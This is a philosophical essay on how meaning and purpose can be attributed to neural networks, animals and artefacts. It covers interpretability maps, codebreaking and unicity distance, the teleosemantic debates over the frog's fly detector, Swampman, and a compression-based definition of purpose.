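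Their experiments go further than the theorem, because some of the networks could not do the task. On the task with two pairs, the most complicated map reached over 80% accuracy on a small network with random weights. They also tested Pythia, a family of language models that researchers can examine at many stages of training. The models had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" (the answer is Juana). With a complicated map, models of every size, including two small ones that never learned the task, matched an algorithm for it perfectly before any training.

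Two other results suggest what is wrong with these maps. First, accuracy was low when the test sentences used different names from those used to find the map. Second, in the largest model, which began to learn the task around training step 3,000, an eight-layer map was almost perfect from the start, whereas linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained. Success with the eight-layer map doesn't show what the model has learned, because the map does equally well when the model has learned nothing. The linear result is better evidence, although Sutter and colleagues admit they can't justify this preference formally. They also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so linear maps may also contribute part of the solution.

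Geiger and colleagues describe the theorem as a stronger form of Putnam's and Searle's arguments, but they still accept the permissive definition of implementation because they think even a very complicated map gives an experimenter real control over the network. They distinguish implementing an algorithm from being *explained* by it. In their view, a good explanation is compact and predicts behaviour in new cases. For example, a child who has learned the general algorithm for comparing pairs should also succeed when the second pair consists of arrows instead of faces.

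Suppose a network follows an algorithm on every input but one. A slightly longer algorithm with an exception for that input would describe the network perfectly, and by that description the network never makes a mistake. According to Geiger and colleagues, we can say that the network misrepresents the input only if we have some reason to prefer the simpler, less accurate description.

Allowing only linear maps doesn't remove every false match. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model with two coordinates. One makes the next verb singular (−0.5) or plural (+0.5), and the other records whether the subject is a man (−1) or a woman (+1) but has no effect on anything. A rotation by 45 degrees creates one new coordinate from their sum and another from their difference. If a researcher takes a sentence about one man and replaces only the sum with its value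 from a sentence about one woman, the gender coordinate rises from −1 to 0 and the verb coordinate from −0.5 to +0.5, so the model produces a plural verb. The rotation created this link between gender and the verb, but the experiment seems to show that the model uses gender to choose between "is" and "are". The paper reports such false features in real models, in tests of grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

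### What a codebreaker can prove

Dennett's general answer to worries about rival interpretations is what he calls the cryptographer's constraint. In an exchange of letters with the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, he points out that it is hard to compose even a small crossword with two different solutions. It would be vastly harder to build two versions of Google Translate that worked equally well on everything people have ever said but gave conflicting translations. In practice, someone who finds a sensible decoding of a long message has found the only one. McCarthy had made the same comparison for thermostats, and information theory lets us quantify the constraint.

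In a substitution cipher, each letter of the alphabet always stands for the same other letter. There are 26! possible keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶, so identifying one takes log₂(26!) ≈ 88 bits of information. If all strings of letters were equally likely, each letter would carry log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits. English is so predictable that a letter carries only about 1.5, which leaves 3.2 redundant bits. A random string of *n* letters therefore has a chance of about 2^(−3.2*n*) of being sensible English, and the expected number of wrong keys that give a sensible text is roughly:

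2⁸⁸ × 2^(−3.2*n*) = 2^(88 − 3.2*n*)

The expected number falls to one when *n* is 88 ÷ 3.2, or about 28 letters. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, called this length the unicity distance. For a message of 40 letters, the expected number is about one trillionth. The estimate assumes each wrong key produces random letters, which isn't quite true, since two keys that differ only in how they treat *q* and *z* give almost the same text. But it explains why newspaper cryptograms have one solution.

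The result is different if the key is as long as the message. Suppose the sender shifts each letter forward in the alphabet by a separate secret number, and the coded message is ROCK. If the shifts were 10, 10, 17 and 21, the original was HELP. If they were 25, 21, 14 and 21, it was STOP. For every four-letter word, there is a key that turns it into ROCK. Each additional letter provides 3.2 bits of evidence about the key but adds 4.7 bits of key to discover, so a longer message never makes the key easier to identify.

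Putnam's map is a key of this second sort, because every minute of the rock's history needs a new line in the table. For `n` equal to a million, the table would have a million and one lines. The compiler's map needs only a few lines and works for every `n` the registers can hold. We could replace the rock's table with a short rule, such as "find the state the loop would be in after this many minutes", but then the map contains the loop itself and the rock supplies only the time. The forum post *Refuting Searle’s wall, Putnam’s rock, and Johnson’s popcorn* makes the same point with a list of consecutive whole numbers, which can "run" any program if step *N* corresponds to the number *N*.

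A successful map is therefore evidence of meaning only if it is much simpler than what it accounts for. The eight-layer maps also fail this test, because they have enough adjustable numbers to supply the algorithm the researchers hoped to find in the network.

### Who decides what is simple

The length of a map depends on the language we write it in. If a language had a single word for the rock's whole table, Putnam's map would be very short. Chalmers has a related reason for not dismissing the rock's states as "unnatural". He doubts that any objective distinction between natural and unnatural states could rule them out.

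By a standard result in the theory of computation, switching between two general-purpose programming languages changes the length of the shortest description by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. A language with a special word for the rock's table would need an enormous translator, because the translator would have to contain the table. The difference between ordinary languages is small compared with a million-line table but not compared with a description of a thermostat, so for simple devices the choice of language may decide which reading is simplest.

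For neural networks, the usual proposal is to treat linear maps as simple. One reason is that each layer starts by forming weighted sums of its inputs, so later layers can easily use information that a linear map can extract. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) offers another reason, based on the idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so any two networks that solve a hard task are likely to be similar. The paper proves that for common kinds of network, minimal solutions to the same tasks are related by linear maps. This justification doesn't depend on taste, but most trained networks are probably not minimal. Geiger and colleagues also cite small networks that store sequences in ways no linear map can extract, and they expect the right limit on maps to vary with the system and the task.

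Researchers can test a map without an agreed measure of simplicity by trying it on new names and on an untrained network. If it fails on the new names, or works just as well on the untrained network, it is poor evidence, however short it is.

### Dictionaries without translations

If structure limits interpretation as much as Dennett thinks, we should be able to translate between two languages without any examples of translation, and to some extent we can. Language models represent each word as a point in space, placed according to how people use the word. *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard, 2025) reports that the arrangement of these points is similar enough across languages for researchers to build bilingual dictionaries from it without paired texts.

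Words can sometimes be matched across languages using only the distances between them. Suppose that in English the distance from "dog" to "cat" is 2, from "dog" to "car" 7, and from "cat" to "car" 8. A second language has three unknown words X, Y and Z, with distances of 7 between X and Y, 2 between Y and Z, and 8 between X and Z. The distances match only if X is "car", Y is "dog" and Z is "cat". If all three distances had been equal, all six possible matchings would have fitted. Real systems do this with thousands of words and approximate distances, and a linear map is often enough. Jha and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to embeddings, the lists of numbers that models use to represent whole texts, and translated between different models' embeddings without any paired examples.

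Søgaard argues that such dictionaries would be impossible if language models had learned only grammar and the relations between words. He concludes that the models have at least "weak" referential semantics, meaning a relation between their words and some other representation of the world, such as another language or a set of images. He distinguishes this from "strong" reference to the world itself. This distinction matters because a perfect match between two descriptions doesn't determine what either is about, as with Fodor's programs for chess and war.

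The philosopher W. V. Quine argued in *Word and Object* (1960) that translation is indeterminate even for a linguist who lives among the speakers and watches what they respond to. A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but "undetached rabbit part" would fit as well, because whenever a rabbit is present, so are its parts. Asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one doesn't help, because a rival translator can take the speakers' expression for "is the same as" to mean "belongs to the same animal as", and their answers will fit both translations. Quine held that whole translation manuals could conflict with one another yet each fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, and that no further fact would make one of them correct.

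Unsupervised dictionaries don't refute Quine. They show that "gavagai" has the same place among the words of its language as "rabbit" in English, which both of his translators can accept. The cryptographer's constraint doesn't refute him either. The calculation about 28 letters shows that an unrelated key will almost never produce a sensible text, but Quine's rival manual is the ordinary manual with a few systematic changes. It is therefore only slightly longer, and a preference for simplicity counts against it only slightly.

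Simplicity is a good reason to reject a reading on which a sweeping robot is playing chess, but it gives little help in choosing between "make the floor clean" and "make the floor look clean". Both are short, and each accounts for most of what the robot does. Many disputes about the goals of machines are between readings as close as these.

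## How causes and functions fix what a frog's detector represents

When two readings are about equally simple, something else has to decide between them. One candidate is what causes a state, and another is what the state is for. Philosophers have tested both ideas on an example taken from work on frog vision that Jerome Lettvin and colleagues published in 1959. If something small and dark moves through a frog's field of view, certain cells in its visual system fire and the frog darts out its tongue. In a pond the object is usually a fly, but the frog will also snap at a pellet that someone flicks past it. Most people would say that it has then made a mistake. The example is a useful test because a frog has no language and no designer, so nobody's intentions can explain why snapping at the pellet counts as a mistake.

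### What the frequencies leave open

As the thermostat and candle examples showed, a state cannot simply mean whatever causes it. Fodor called this difficulty the disjunction problem. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joan sees a small fox and believes that a cat is present. The simplest causal theory would count her mistake as a true belief about "a cat or a small fox". The problem also arises without a mistake. If Mick talks about his childhood dog, Scott may start thinking about his own childhood cat, and the theory would then have to include talk about dogs in what Scott's thought is about.

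Replacing "whatever causes it" with probabilities doesn't help. Suppose that a fly is in front of the frog 10% of the time, and that the detector fires on 90% of flies and on 5% of the occasions when there is no fly. In 1,000 typical moments, we would expect:

| | Detector fires | Detector is silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No fly | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The probability of a fly, given that the detector fires, is:

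P(fly | fires) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.09 / 0.135 = 2/3

Firing is good evidence of a fly, since it raises the probability of one from 10% to about 67%. But the table records only how often things happen together, which isn't enough to make the 45 firings without a fly mistakes. If a pellet was present at every one of them, then firing raises the probability of "a fly or a pellet" to 100%. Under a rule that a state means whatever it makes most probable, firing would therefore mean "a fly or a pellet", and the detector would never misfire. The rule always favours disjunctions, because "a fly or a pellet" can't be less probable than "a fly".

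The strength of a correlation is a poor guide to what a signal represents. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, argues that the strongest correlations are usually with things the signal doesn't represent. A nerve cell's activity correlates best with the activity of the cells connected to it, and much less well with anything in the pond. An animal may also depend on a signal that indicates only a slightly higher probability of a predator, because missing one would be fatal.

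Researchers who compare neural networks face the same difficulty. Huh and colleagues (2024) found that as networks improve, they become more alike in which inputs they treat as similar, even if one was trained on text and another on images. Their Platonic Representation Hypothesis suggests that this happens because all the networks are approximating a single underlying reality. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, reply that this similarity shows that two networks organise their inputs alike, but not what any of their states is about or which states are errors. They also cite a follow-up by Gröger and colleagues, who showed that larger networks have more chances to match by accident, and that many of the reported similarities disappeared after correcting for this.

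### A function to indicate

Fred Dretske added the idea of function to a causal theory to try to explain how a state can misrepresent. He started with a strict relation he called indication. A state indicates a condition only if the condition holds and, given suitable background conditions, the state makes it certain. A ringing doorbell indicates a visitor if nothing else in the neighbourhood rings doorbells. If people began making doorbells out of nuts and squirrels set them off, the sound would no longer indicate a visitor. Nothing can indicate a visitor who isn't there, so indication alone can't explain misrepresentation. Dretske proposed that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. A doorbell can have the function of indicating visitors even while a squirrel is ringing it, so it can represent a visitor who isn't there.

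It is hard to see how the frog's detector could acquire such a function. Natural selection could favour the detector for indicating flies only if some of its firings did indicate flies. If a third of the firings had other causes, none of them indicated flies by the strict definition. Dretske could say that the background conditions exclude pellets, but he would need a reason that doesn't already assume that firing at pellets is a mistake.

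He noticed a further problem with certain marine bacteria that cannot tolerate oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, which in their habitat leads them down into low-oxygen mud. A bar magnet held above them will draw them up into water with more oxygen, which kills them. This is a case of misrepresentation only if the magnets have the function of indicating low-oxygen mud. If their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they are still indicating it correctly. Evolution gives no obvious reason to prefer either description, since the magnets guided the bacteria to the mud by responding to the field.

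Human vision raises the same problem. A person who sees a chair across the room represents the chair, not the light it reflects, although the light is a more immediate cause of what happens in the brain. Dretske answered that a creature can represent the more distant thing if it can keep learning new ways to detect it, because no fixed list of nearby signals would then cover every way of detecting it. Barry Loewer objected that learning stops at death, at which point the list is complete. Dretske's answer also seems to imply that no innate perception can be wrong.

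### Errors that depend on correct uses

Fodor wanted to explain error without using functions. His theory, asymmetric dependence, concerns what would happen if one causal link were broken. Foxes make Joan think of cats only because cats do, and some foxes look like cats. If cats no longer made her think of cats, foxes wouldn't either. But if she learned to recognise foxes, cats would still make her think of cats. The fox link depends on the cat link, but not the reverse. On Fodor's theory, her thought is therefore about cats, and it is mistaken when a fox causes it.

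The frog has no similar asymmetry between flies and pellets. Both excite the detector because they are small, dark and moving. A change in the frog's eyes that made it blind to flies would normally make it blind to pellets too, and vice versa. However, the link between flies and the detector does depend asymmetrically on a link between small, dark, moving things in general and the detector. If flies were large and pale, they would no longer excite the detector, but small, dark, moving things still would. This suggests that the detector represents something small, dark and moving, so the frog is right about the pellet. The same reasoning might suggest that the detector represents a certain pattern of light on the retina, because small, dark, moving things excite it only by casting that pattern.

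The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects instead that Fodor's causal laws apply only to an "intact" perceiver. An injury to Joan's brain might make foxes the only things that cause her to think of cats, and Fodor wouldn't want that to change what her thought is about. But "intact" presumably means her perception is working properly, in which case the theory relies on the idea of function it was supposed to avoid.

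### Food, or something small, dark and moving

Most teleosemantic theories hold that a part's function is, roughly, the effect that led natural selection to favour parts of that type. Natural selection thus supplies a standard for when a detector is wrong, but it doesn't determine which fact about the frog's prey the detector should match. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander gave different answers to that question.

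Millikan looks at how other systems use a signal. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. Diving is worth the effort only if there is danger, so a slap means danger at that place and time. A honeybee's dance works by the same principle but carries more detail. Two seconds of vertical waggling might mean nectar 400 metres away in the direction of the sun. One rule pairs variations in the dance with variations in the nectar's location, so each dance has its own content.

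To find the content of a signal, Millikan looks at past occasions when responding to it helped the animal's ancestors survive or reproduce, and asks what the signal had to match for the response to help. These occasions may have been rare. Most sperm never fertilise an egg, but fertilising eggs explains why there are sperm. In the same way, most beaver alarms could be false and still mean danger. Tongue-snapping fed the frog's ancestors only if food was there when the detector fired. Millikan concludes that the firing means "frog food here now", so the frog is wrong about the pellet.

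One worry is that this makes contents too rich, since frogs also needed oxygen to benefit from a snap. Defenders of Millikan reply that the content includes only conditions specific to the times when the detector fires, and oxygen was there all along. Neander objected that a diseased fly or a nearby crow could also have cancelled the benefit, so the detector might have to mean something like "uninfected food with no crow around". Millikan answered that it could have this content only if the frog's visual system could pick up signs of infection or of crows, and it can't. This reply makes content depend partly on what the visual system can detect, which is also the starting point of Neander's own theory.

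Neander holds that a sensory state represents what the system was selected for responding to. A frog's eye responds to size, darkness and movement but not to nutritional value. Selection cannot favour a sensitivity that no ancestor had, so the detector's firing means that something small, dark and moving is present. Neander answers the problem of the magnetic bacteria by arguing that the frog's visual system responds to patterns of light as a means of responding to objects, not the other way round, so its states represent the objects.

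On this theory, the frog isn't mistaken about the pellet, though it can make other mistakes. A frog with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain that relays signals from the senses, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own legs. *Content is pragmatic* (Egan, 2020) explains that Neander supports her theory with detailed work on toads. Certain cells in the toad's brain fire when a worm-like shape moves past, even if it isn't food, but food that doesn't look like a moving worm doesn't trigger prey-catching. A scientist who wants to know how the toad sees will find "moving worm-like thing" a more useful description than "food". Millikan replies that nutritional value is invisible, so if animals represented only what can cause their sensations, it would be hard to explain how a tortoise could think there is food in a certain direction.

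The two theories can give very different error rates for the same frog. Suppose that 40 of the 45 firings without a fly were responses to pellets and other small, dark, moving things that the frog can't eat, and the other five happened with nothing there. If every fly was edible, 45 of the 135 firings were mistakes according to Millikan's theory (a third), but only five were according to Neander's (about 4%).

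### One history, several functions

Millikan and Neander could agree about every event in the evolution of frogs and still disagree about what the detector represents. To show why, Fodor imagined a pond where all flies, and only flies, are small, dark and moving. A frog that snaps at flies and one that snaps at small, dark, moving things would eat the same meals there. Selection could not favour one over the other, so it gives no reason to describe the detector's function in one way rather than the other.

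The problem remains even if some flies are pale and some dark specks are inedible, because selection usually favours a trait for a series of effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Neander's example of a population of antelopes with an altered form of haemoglobin, the molecule that carries oxygen in the blood. The antelopes take up more oxygen, so they can climb higher and reach better summer pasture, which improves their health and helps them survive and breed. Selection favoured the molecule for all of these effects. Similarly, it favoured the frog's detector for responding to small, dark, moving things, helping the frog catch them, and getting the frog fed. Neander's theory picks out an early step in this series and Millikan's a later one. Each gives a definite answer, but choosing between them requires something other than the history of selection.

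Nicholas Agar thinks the detector represents small, dark, moving frog food. Manolo Martínez thinks it represents flies, because flies are the natural kind that explains why these properties occur together. Dennett and Karl Bergman accept that there is no single right answer. Bergman compares this indeterminacy to ordinary vagueness and expects human beliefs to be more definite.

How we describe what a brain state represents can affect what we take an animal to want. Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimu, which were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a brain state that red things produce. These kimu enjoy the state, so they climb the nearest hill every morning to see the sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and that is the only reason the mutation spread. On Millikan's theory, the brain state means "no snorf here". Pietroski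 objected that if someone planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu would happily walk over to it. They may never have seen a snorf and might not recognise one. Carolyn Price defends Millikan's reading by arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than looking at something red. But Millikan's reading would be a poor guide to the kimu's behaviour, because it would lead us to expect them to stay away from the flag.

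The debate has been mostly about belief-like states, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. David Papineau is an exception because he begins with desires. On his theory, a desire is for whatever effect it has the biological purpose of producing. The content of a belief is then, roughly, the condition that guarantees that acting on the belief will satisfy the desire. If a desire for food and some other state together send a person to the fridge, the other state is the belief that there is food in the fridge.

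The desire for food, like the antelope's haemoglobin, leads to a series of effects. The person moves, eats, absorbs nutrients and becomes more likely to have descendants. Selection favoured the desire because of all these effects, so any of them might be its purpose. Papineau later proposed that a desire is for its most immediate effect, as identified by an analysis that treats the desire as a single working part of the organism. This rules out absorbing nutrients and having descendants, but philosophers dispute whether it leaves exactly one answer.

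### Shea's account

Shea thinks Millikan's theory works well for signals between animals but is harder to apply to brains. The theory requires an identifiable system that uses each signal, and the brain's circuits are so full of feedback and cross-connections that there may be no such system. Shea's own account has three parts.

The first is a task function, an outcome that a system has the job of producing. Getting food, for example, is a task function of the frog. The system must produce the outcome in response to a range of inputs and in a range of conditions. A plant that closes its flowers in response to changes in both temperature and light barely qualifies, and one that responds only to temperature doesn't. The system must also produce the outcome because natural selection favoured it, because the system learned it from feedback, or because it helped an individual organism stay alive.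 For artefacts, it is enough that someone designed the system to produce it. Since evolution isn't required, even Swampman, an imaginary duplicate of a person formed by chance, could begin to acquire task functions through learning and survival soon after it appeared.

The next part is a relation that the system can exploit between its internal states and the world. This may be a correlation, as between the frog's detector and food, or a structural match, as between a map and a town. Rats have cells that each fire when the animal is in a particular place, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. A rat can therefore use the relations between the cells to plan a route.

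Finally, an internal process must use this relation to perform the task. A correlation between a frog's skin temperature and the season wouldn't give the skin any content if nothing in the frog used that correlation to get food. Shea calls a correlation *unmediated* if it helps explain the system's success without relying on a further correlation. The correlation between the detector and small, dark things explains how frogs get fed only if we add that small, dark things tend to be nutritious. The correlation between the detector and nutritious flying objects needs no such addition, so on Shea's account the detector represents a nutritious flying object.

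Frances Egan accepts most of this account but not the last step. It is equally true that the detector fires in response to flies, to small, dark, moving things, and to nutritious flying objects. The frog benefits from all three correlations, and none is more direct than the others. The correlation with nutritious objects gives a neater explanation only because we have already described the task as getting nutrients. Egan concludes that favoring this correlation reflects a preference of theorists rather than a fact about the frog. Shea replies that causal explanations describe objective relations. Egan agrees, but objects that there are too many such relations. In her view, saying that a state represents flies is a convenient gloss on facts about correlations and success, which provide the whole explanation. Heemskerk disagrees with this more general view and presents a case from neuroscience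 in which, he argues, content is essential to the explanation.

Egan's objection is persuasive when the choice is between "fly", "nutritious flying object" and "small, dark, moving thing", but less so against Shea's account as a whole, because the facts about the task still rule out many readings. Catching pellets never helped frogs survive, so "a fly or a pellet" is a poor candidate even though it fits the table of firings perfectly.

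### What a symbol was optimised to reflect

In AI alignment researcher Abram Demski's version of teleosemantics, a symbol means what it has been optimised to reflect accurately. He came to this view while trying to explain why a map is about a territory. A match between the two isn't enough to explain this, because a match works in both directions and nobody thinks the territory is about the map.

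Mutual information has the same limitation. It measures how much we learn about one thing, on average, by observing another. Before we look at the frog's detector, our uncertainty about whether a fly is present is 0.469 bits. Afterwards, it averages 0.203 bits. If we instead observe whether there is a fly, our uncertainty about the detector falls from 0.571 bits to 0.305. In both cases we gain:

0.469 − 0.203 = 0.571 − 0.305 = 0.266 bits

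Evolution adjusted frogs' detectors to fit the presence of prey, but nothing adjusted the prey to fit the detectors. This optimisation gives us a reason, which the numbers alone do not, to say that the detector is about flies rather than the flies being about the detector. Similarly, a mapmaker changes the map until it matches the hills.

Demski's account also explains how a large set of beliefs can be wrong all at once. A blindfolded woman in Paris might think she is in London and have a detailed but entirely mistaken picture of the streets around her. On Demski's account, her beliefs are false beliefs about her surroundings, because she was trying to get her surroundings right. If her beliefs were instead about whatever they fitted best, they might be true beliefs about some other place.

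The account doesn't settle what the frog's detector means, because it leaves open what evolution optimised it to reflect. We could approach this by considering which changes selection would favour. If pellets were common, a mutation that made frogs ignore them without missing any flies would probably spread, which supports Millikan's reading. Neander could reply that no such mutation occurred, and that selection can act only on differences between animals that exist.

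A reader of Demski's essay suggested that the account leads to a regress. To find out what "thermodynamics" refers to, we may have to look at what the people who developed the concept were trying to describe. But then we are explaining a word's meaning by the goals in someone's mind, and those goals need explaining too. The reply in the same discussion was that some optimisation doesn't require a mind. Natural selection shaped the frog's detector without representing anything, so the regress can end there, although tracing some meanings back that far might involve much of the history of life.

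Another commenter pointed out that Demski had described the direction of fit of the detective's list but not the shopper's. Demski agreed that a full account should cover both and said he expected the belief-like direction to be easier. To identify a system's goal, we need to know which of the outcomes it brings about guided its behaviour. The kimu both saw something red and left fewer kimu in the valley for the snorf to eat. The history of selection and the experiment with the flag suggest different answers about which of these outcomes guided them.

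## Whether a heart formed by chance has a purpose

Philosophers who disagree about what the frog's detector represents mostly agree that the answer depends on the detector's past. In 1987, the philosopher Donald Davidson described a creature that has no past. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. His body breaks up into its elements, and by coincidence the tree turns into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell the difference. *What Really Lives in the Swamp* (2025) lists two earlier versions of the story, by Boorse in 1976 and by Ruth Millikan in 1984.

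Swampman's heart beats exactly as Davidson's did, but if functions come from natural selection, it is not *for* pumping blood, because selection never favoured this heart or any ancestor of it. A leaky valve would not be a fault, since the heart was never supposed to do anything. Teleosemantic theories based on selection also imply that Swampman has no beliefs and means nothing by its words. Davidson agreed about the words, but for a different reason. He thought Swampman couldn't recognise his friends because it had never met them.

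### Why defenders of history accept this

Millikan's *On Swampkinds* (1996) argues that nothing about Swampman sets a standard for its organs. Swampman is neither strong nor weak, because those words compare an individual with its biological group, and Swampman has none. Its organs work neither properly nor improperly, except relative to an observer's interests. If its brain would make good soup for cannibals, making soup is as much the brain's function as thinking.

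Millikan argues that even if Swampman would respond to Davidson's wife just as Davidson did, this doesn't show that its thoughts are about her, because there is no principled way to decide which responses count. Swampman's actual responses include mistakes, as when it takes her sister in the garden for her and never finds out. They also leave out things it may think about but never encounter, such as molybdenum, so we would also have to include what it would do in other situations. But in some of those the wife is wearing a disguise, and in others the double of one of Davidson's more distant friends has moved from Australia to Berkeley. To exclude these as abnormal, we need a standard of normal conditions, and Millikan thinks only history can supply one.

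David Papineau offers a different defence in *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying About Swampman*, comparing teleosemantics with the discovery that water is H₂O. Chemists found out what the clear, drinkable liquid in our world is made of. We can imagine a liquid with a different composition, XYZ, that looks and tastes the same, but this is no evidence against their finding. Similarly, Papineau claims only that the states we call beliefs are in fact products of selection, and an imaginary creature can't refute that.

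A graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, asked Papineau whether it would then be all right to kill Swamppeople for meat. Papineau agreed that this would clearly be wrong, but answered that our moral concern follows the role a state plays, not whatever fills that role in our world, just as someone dying of thirst would not turn down XYZ. He also accepted that real Swamppeople would be a more serious problem, because if there were many of them, selection would no longer be what all believers have in common.

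Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, argues that dismissing Swampman as fictitious does not work. Peter Schulte objects to the comparison with water because being H₂O explains how water behaves, whereas a history of selection doesn't explain how a brain state behaves now. Swampman's brain states behave the same way without one. Papineau (2022), in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, replies that the essence of a natural kind has to explain why certain features occur together in all its members. Sophisticated eyes, for example, have evolved separately in dozens of lineages. Animals' representational systems tend to share several features, such as recognising an object from many angles and improving through conditioning. Similar selection pressures explain why these features repeatedly occur together.

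This may be a good reason for biologists to group evolved systems together and leave Swampman out. But Papineau concedes that history might not add much to our understanding of how representation works today. So it doesn't help much if we want to know which of a heart's present features make pumping its purpose.

### How come, and what for

Two alignment researchers, Ramana Kumar and John Wentworth, and the philosopher Steve Petersen discuss that question in *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose* (2024). Kumar starts from Dennett's distinction between two senses of "why": "how come?", which is about causes, and "what for?", which is about purposes. Kumar thinks evolution answers the first question by explaining how anything as improbable as a heart came to exist. But it doesn't explain what it means to have a function, and he thinks it is a mistake to deny that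 a swamp heart, one formed by chance, has one.

Wentworth's example is junk DNA, which evolved but does nothing, so having evolved is not enough to give something a function. Millikan could accept this, because she thinks a function requires selection for a particular effect. The swamp heart is a better example for Kumar, since it pumps blood without any history of selection.

Petersen separates functions that a thing has "for itself" from those that depend on someone else's intentions. A mechanism has a function for itself if the system it belongs to benefits when it works. A heart has such a function because it keeps an animal alive, but a hammer's function depends on what the carpenter uses it for. If the carpenter starts using the hammer only as a doorstop, Petersen sees no deep fact about whether it still has the function of driving nails. By this criterion, Swampman's heart would have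 a function from its first beat, because Swampman would die without it. Petersen admits he doesn't know exactly where to draw the line between a part of a system and a tool it uses.

Kumar argues that the hammer's function is also a fact about the hammer. Whatever anyone intends, its shape makes it good for driving nails, fairly good for holding a door and useless for staying afloat. Wentworth gives a jigsaw puzzle as a clearer example, since many kinds of alien mind would probably see the pieces as meant to fit together. Petersen suspects that knowing somebody designed the puzzle influences us. He asks about pieces of driftwood that someone spent decades collecting because they happen to fit together into an almost solid sphere.

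Wentworth answers that the pieces had no such purpose while they were scattered around the world, but the pile does. He would say the same of an identical pile that washed up by chance, because it would look just like something a person had optimised. As the pieces drift apart, optimisation gradually loses its advantage over chance as an explanation, so he doesn't need an exact distance at which the purpose disappears.

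### Purpose as a short description

Petersen likes the idea that a real thing is one we can describe briefly, but he points out that this applies to rocks too. Wentworth therefore specifies what form the description must take. Sometimes the shortest program that produces some data has the form:

*argmax over x of objective(x), subject to constraints(x)*

Argmax means "the option with the highest score". If an argmax program is much shorter than any alternative, Wentworth says the data "is well-modeled as having been optimized for" that objective. This definition does not refer to the data's history.

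Suppose that 20 mirrors stand in a field, each tilted at one of ten angles. Listing their angles takes:

20 × log₂ 10 ≈ 66 bits

Now suppose that these are the angles that send the most light to the top of a nearby tower. If stating this objective takes 15 bits, the description is 51 bits shorter than the list. This is strong evidence against chance. Even after a penalty for the objective's length, the angles are about 3 × 10¹⁵ times as probable if something optimised them as if they were set at random.

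If a storm then knocks some mirrors out of position, we can keep the objective and add a list of exceptions. Each exception takes about 4.3 bits to say which mirror it is and 3.2 to say which of the nine wrong angles it has, or 7.5 in all:

| Mirrors out of position | Length with the objective (bits) | Saving (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 51 |
| 2 | 30 | 36 |
| 4 | 45 | 21 |
| 6 | 60 | 6 |
| 7 | 67 | −1 |

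Once seven mirrors have moved, listing all the angles is shorter. A more efficient code for the exceptions would raise this threshold slightly, but the saving would still shrink as more mirrors moved.

The test builds on Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991), which uses the example of a picture made of 900 black or white dots. The dots show five black bars with some random dots mixed in. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If a quarter of the dots are the wrong colour, an efficient code needs about 730 bits for the errors and a few more to describe the bars, so it saves about 150. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone finds that description.

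The bars are a real pattern but aren't for anything, so Wentworth also requires the short description to contain an objective. One of Dennett's examples comes close to this. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on or off by a single rule, depending on how many of their neighbours are on. In principle, somebody could build a chess-playing computer out of these cells, though it might need about 10¹³ of them. An observer who realised it was playing chess could predict its next move by looking for the best one, instead of calculating the state of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps.

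### The cost of stating an objective

Any object maximises the objective "be exactly this object", but this doesn't give everything a purpose, because the objective isn't a short description. To state it for the mirrors, we would have to say what "this" is by listing all 20 angles, which takes the same 66 bits as before. Dennett makes a similar point about giving each picture a name. Sending the letter F seems much shorter than sending 900 dots, but a system with a name for every possible picture would need names up to 900 bits long.

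Physics raises a different problem because its laws can themselves be written as optimisations. A thrown ball, for instance, follows the path that minimises a quantity called action (strictly, small changes to the path make almost no difference to the action). Wentworth treats physics as background knowledge and asks whether a *further* objective would shorten the description. A soap bubble has the smallest surface that can hold its air, but this already follows from surface tension, so adding the objective saves nothing. The laws of optics don't determine how somebody has tilted 20 mirrors, so an objective could still shorten that description.

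Petersen further argues that if we knew the initial state of the universe and all its laws, we might not need objectives to describe anything. He accepts that ordinary observers can't do this and that an optimisation is often the best short description available to them. But then the test is about which descriptions are useful to observers like us, as Dennett's intentional stance is.

The saving also depends on what an observer already knows. The 15-bit figure assumed an observer who knew where the mirrors, sun and tower were and how light reflects. If another observer needed 60 bits to state the objective, the saving would be only six bits. A reader of the dialogue gives the example of a superintelligence trained to predict molecular structures, which might struggle to work out what a hammer is for because it has never come across one. Kumar welcomes this dependence because he had worried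 that the test was too objective to allow for real ambiguity about what a hammer is for. He now thinks there could be an objective answer to which patterns are real once we fix a starting point, such as a particular mind or culture.

The choice of programming language also matters, as it did for interpretation maps, and could easily outweigh a saving of 51 bits. It is less likely to matter for a heart, which has billions of cells in the right places for pumping blood.

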